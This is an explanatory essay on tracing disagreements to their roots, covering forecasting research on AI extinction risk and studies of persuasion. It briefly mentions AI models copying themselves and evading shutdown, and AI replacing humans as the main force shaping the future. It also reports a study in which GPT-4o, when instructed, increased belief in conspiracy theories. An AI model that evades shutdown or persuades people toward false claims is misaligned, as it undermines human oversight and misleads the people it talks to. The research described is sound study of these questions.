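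Ana and Ben could try this on their own dispute. Ana thinks that small delays never outweigh a serious injury, however many people they affect. Ben asks about lowering the limit on their road further, from 30 km/h to 20, then to 15, 12 and 10. Each cut would delay each driver by about another 75 seconds. If each cut prevented even one serious injury, Ana's principle would require all four, and cars would move at 10 km/h, the speed of a jogger.

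Ana in turn questions Ben's view that preventing one injury might not be worth 61,000 lost hours. Suppose a man has fallen onto an underground railway line, and the only way to save him from serious injury is to stop every train for an hour, delaying 70,000 passengers. If lost time adds up, Ben should have the same doubt about stopping the trains. He could reply that we owe more to a man we can see on the line than to someone who might be hurt next year, but he would then have to explain why. Ana might decide that delays count once they are long enough, and Ben might decide that many people losing a minute each matters less than he thought.

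## What people find when they trace a dispute to its roots

Ana and Ben are invented, but researchers have also watched real people look for the source of a disagreement. The most detailed record comes from a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their views.

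### Eight weeks on one question

The project followed a larger forecasting tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, argued for four months with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough, so the institute gave a smaller group more time and help.

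It recruited 22 people. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give figures above 10 per cent.

All of them forecast whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

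| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Little of even this small convergence came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, just after the language model GPT-4 was released.

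Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both views, and its account of the other side's arguments largely matched what the other side had written. This is only moderate evidence, as Rosenberg and colleagues admit, because a person can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

### How to score a crux

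Few claims about AI are full cruxes, which would reverse someone's view, so the researchers measured how much each claim would change a forecast. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four more carefully worded questions.

A good crux has to matter and also have a reasonable chance of going either way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7 per cent. Her two possible forecasts average out to her present one, as they should:

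0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

Her forecast will therefore rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, an average movement of about 5.6 points. The researchers didn't use this average, because they thought a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. They used logarithms, which are more sensitive to changes near zero. If a forecast moves from p to q, the size of the change is:

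D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With logarithms to base 10, this gives about 0.0080 for Alice's rise and 0.0027 for her fall. Weighting each by its probability gives the crux's *value of information*:

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045.

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score about 0.217 for Alice. Her crux is therefore worth about 2 per cent of complete knowledge, which was similar to the best scores for the concerned group as a whole. Individuals' own favourite questions scored somewhat higher, with a median of about 5 per cent for concerned participants and 10 per cent for sceptics.

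### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

A second score measured how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's estimates. In theory, it can close almost all of the gap. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 40, but both think catastrophe is 90 per cent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will nearly agree about catastrophe.

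Nobody found a crux like that. The best one asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers illustrate it with two participants whom they call Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned:

| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points |
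|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15 per cent chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael thought 31.5 per cent. The researchers combined these into 22.17 per cent. Weighted by that probability, the two possible gaps average about 21.7 points, one point less than the present gap. On the logarithmic score, resolving the crux removes 5.35 per cent of the disagreement.

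If testers found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael's forecast would rise much further than Blake's. The expected agreement comes from the more likely case, in which testers find nothing and Yael worries less.

Part of the reason for such a low score is arithmetic. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent or higher, since a tenth of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. There are also 70 years between 2030 and 2100. And the participants may have missed a better question or combination of questions, since nobody forecast the combined effect of several surprises.

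They also disagreed about what future events would mean. One question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2071. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI and others as a sign that people had kept powerful AI under control, so finding out whether it happened wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

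Participants also estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic put it at 20 per cent and the median concerned participant at 10 per cent.

But almost nobody thought it would matter much whether AI solved such a problem, so the question was a crux for neither group. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20 per cent if AI solved one and 23.75 per cent if it didn't. The sceptics' median was 0.12 per cent if it did and 0.10 per cent if it didn't.

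### What lay underneath

The two groups agreed about more than their forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40 per cent for the median concerned participant. They disagreed sharply about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

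The two groups even shared some general premises. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought it extraordinary that humanity would die out after hundreds of thousands of years, and the concerned group thought it extraordinary that humanity would survive alongside something cleverer. Both also thought that long chains of specific events are unlikely, but the sceptics said extinction would require such a chain, and the concerned group said survival would. Ana could mark these premises "accepted" on her tree, but that would not bring the groups any closer to agreement.

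The two groups also trusted different people. For the sceptics, the most informative question for 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk. If those researchers did so, the median concerned participant would forecast 6 per cent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts.

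Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that many of the disagreements came from broader differences of outlook. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics relied more on the fact that the world has usually changed slowly. This is a reasonable reading of what participants wrote, but the researchers didn't test it separately. They suggest that training, personality and social incentives may also have contributed.

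The scores also depend on people knowing what would change their minds, which they may not. Given ten minutes, the median concerned participant judged that two AI disasters of increasing size would raise the risk to 37 per cent. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17 per cent, which meant that the disasters were now expected to lower the risk. Concerned participants also often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered them when politicians began to pay attention. The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so we can't infer from the results how most people who disagree about AI would respond, let alone people who disagree about speed limits.

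### Outlooks formed from many cases

On one view of disagreement, we should expect careful disputes to end in a difference of general outlook that neither person can reduce to a premise. Many arguments go wrong long before that point, when people try to shame each other or present one fact as if it settled everything. People who avoid this can agree on what their words mean, review the evidence on both sides and work out which facts matter. If they still disagree, the cause may be the outlook each has formed from hundreds of separate experiences.

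Suppose Ben has seen the council introduce a dozen traffic schemes, most of which caused trouble that nobody predicted. He may distrust the new limit without being able to say what will go wrong. If Ana refutes one of his examples, he still has the others, so his distrust should weaken, but only slightly. A long series of successful schemes ought to weaken it more.

The AI project is consistent with this view but doesn't confirm it, since people who fail to find a decisive premise in eight weeks may simply have run out of time. An outlook can also contain checkable claims. For example, the sceptics thought new technologies spread more slowly than enthusiasts predict, and a historian could test this by comparing past predictions with what happened. The two groups might still dispute which technologies resemble AI, but that question is narrower.

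### When scientists test a dispute together

Scientists have an advantage over the forecasters because they can often run an experiment now. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in 18 adversarial collaborations. Of the 29 who replied, from 13 projects, ten said the project had changed their beliefs, seven said it hadn't, and twelve gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but become a little more open-minded.

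The most common result was a better understanding of when each side's theory holds. In one project, a team discovered that its own choice of analysis was partly responsible for the conflict. The discovery was useful because nobody had recognized that choice as a premise. But nobody from an abandoned project replied, and the figures are based on what people said about their beliefs, so the real success rate may be lower.

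These projects take a lot of work, especially at the start, when opponents have to agree on how to measure things. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help with one in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The dispute grew out of research on whether members of minority groups stand out so much that people overestimate how many there are. We can't tell from one dispute how much AI would help with others, and opponents can agree on an experiment on perception more easily than on a forecast for 2100.

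### How far one person's reasons go

People can trace a dispute to its roots only if each of them has reasons they can state. In *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the American psychologist Deanna Kuhn studied how well people can do this. She interviewed 160 people, from their teens to their sixties, about what makes prisoners return to crime, children fail at school and people lose their jobs. She asked them how they knew, what someone who disagreed might say and how they would reply to that person.

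On average, fewer than half gave what Kuhn counted as genuine evidence. Many told a story instead. Someone might say that a boy whose parents divorce becomes unhappy and stops doing his homework. This describes *how* divorce could cause failure at school, but doesn't show that it does. If Ana asked such a person for a reason, she would get a longer version of the claim, and the regress would end early.

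The interviews can't show that people are unable to do better, because the people interviewed had no time to prepare and couldn't look anything up. In 2000, Sarah Brem and Lance Rips found that people offered evidence more often when asked to imagine having any information they wanted. Some of the people who told Kuhn a story instead of giving evidence may have known what good evidence would be but not had any.

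### Judgements that outlast their reasons

People can also run out of reasons for a judgement and still hold it. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 American students about stories of acts that seem wrong but harmless. In the best known, a brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most students condemned them. An interviewer then challenged every reason the students gave, for example by pointing out that there was no risk of pregnancy. Many students gave up their reasons and still said the act was wrong, though they couldn't say why. The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*.

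Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman objected in 2015 that many people think the siblings could still come to harm, whatever the story says. Others hold that sex between siblings is wrong in itself. When the researchers excluded people who endorsed either reason, only one of 53 participants counted as dumbfounded.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that endorsing a reason suggested by a researcher doesn't show that a person's judgement rests on it. In three studies, they excluded from the analysis only people who had both endorsed a reason and stated it themselves. In two of the studies, people also had to apply reasons about harm consistently to other cases to be excluded. Few people met all three conditions, and the researchers again found dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgement they can't give reasons for.

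The numbers therefore depend on what counts as a reason. "Sex between siblings is wrong" may be a first principle, in which case the student has reached the end of the regress and has no further reason to give. It may also just restate the disputed judgement. We can't tell which from the interviews, and Ben would have the same problem if Ana simply repeated that small delays never outweigh a serious injury. The interviews do suggest that people may keep a judgement after their stated reasons for it are defeated, at least in the half-hour after they first hear a strange story from an interviewer who disagrees with everything they say.

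### Asking how a policy would work

Asking people how a policy would work, rather than why they support it, may show that they don't understand it. People tend to think they understand how things such as zips and toilets work until they try to explain them, a mistake psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested whether the same is true of political policies. In their first experiment, about 200 Americans rated their understanding of policies such as a flat tax, then tried to explain step by step how some of them would work. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower, and their opinions became slightly less extreme. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their opinions didn't become more moderate.

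Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio ran three close replications, published in 2021, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again admitted to understanding a policy less after explaining it, but they held their positions just as strongly. So Ben may not do better by asking Ana "How would that work?" instead of "Why?" Perhaps many people's support for a policy never depended on knowing how it works. They may trust whoever proposed it or care about its aim.

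### Replies fitted to a person's own reasons

The studies so far suggest that arguments about people's reasons seldom change their beliefs. The best evidence against this comes from research on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that facts could almost never change belief in these theories, because believers want them to be true or treat contrary evidence as part of the plot.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then responded to that evidence in three rounds of written conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. In the first experiment, belief fell about 17 points more among those who discussed their theory than in the control group, on a scale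 from 0 to 100. This drop of roughly a fifth persisted two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended below the middle of the scale.

The method resembles Ana's search, since the model started from what each person took to be evidence. Someone who doubts the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 because jet fuel can't melt steel needs to hear that steel weakens long before it melts, which they wouldn't learn from a general lecture on conspiracy theories. But most participants still believed to some degree, and the researchers measured belief by what participants they had paid reported to them. The control conversations were about other subjects, so the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of tailoring the reply to the person from the effect of hearing good evidence at all.

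Later experiments tested other explanations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2025 that the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without facts or evidence. Whether people think they are talking to a human or an AI seems to matter less. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a 2025 experiment with 955 people, some of whom thought they were talking to a human expert. Those people's confidence in their conspiracy beliefs fell about as much as that of people who knew they were talking to an AI.

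An experiment on ordinary debating topics offers uncertain evidence to the contrary. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37 per cent higher odds of moving towards that opponent's view. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 83 per cent. Agreement may also have influenced what people believed about their opponent, since those who agreed may have been readier to decide that they had lost to a machine than to a person.

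The success with conspiracy theories and the failure with AI risk are compatible. A conspiracy theory usually makes claims about past events that somebody has already investigated, so a well-informed opponent can answer them. The sceptics and concerned forecasters were disagreeing about what would happen by 2100, so they had no such findings to consult, and both sides had already heard the main arguments.

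A reply tailored to someone's reasons can also mislead them. In experiments that Costello and colleagues released in 2026, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. When told to argue for the theory, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief. People are evidently open to argument about such beliefs, but the fact that an argument changed someone's mind doesn't show that it was a good one.

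Hearing both sides may offer some protection. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compares how well people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing two AI advisers argue for opposite answers, or a single adviser who argues for the right answer only half the time. Participants judged the claims more accurately after a debate, though those who started with sceptical views improved less than those with mainstream ones. The researchers could check the answers to all these claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether a debate would have helped the forecasters, or Ana and Ben with their lost minutes.
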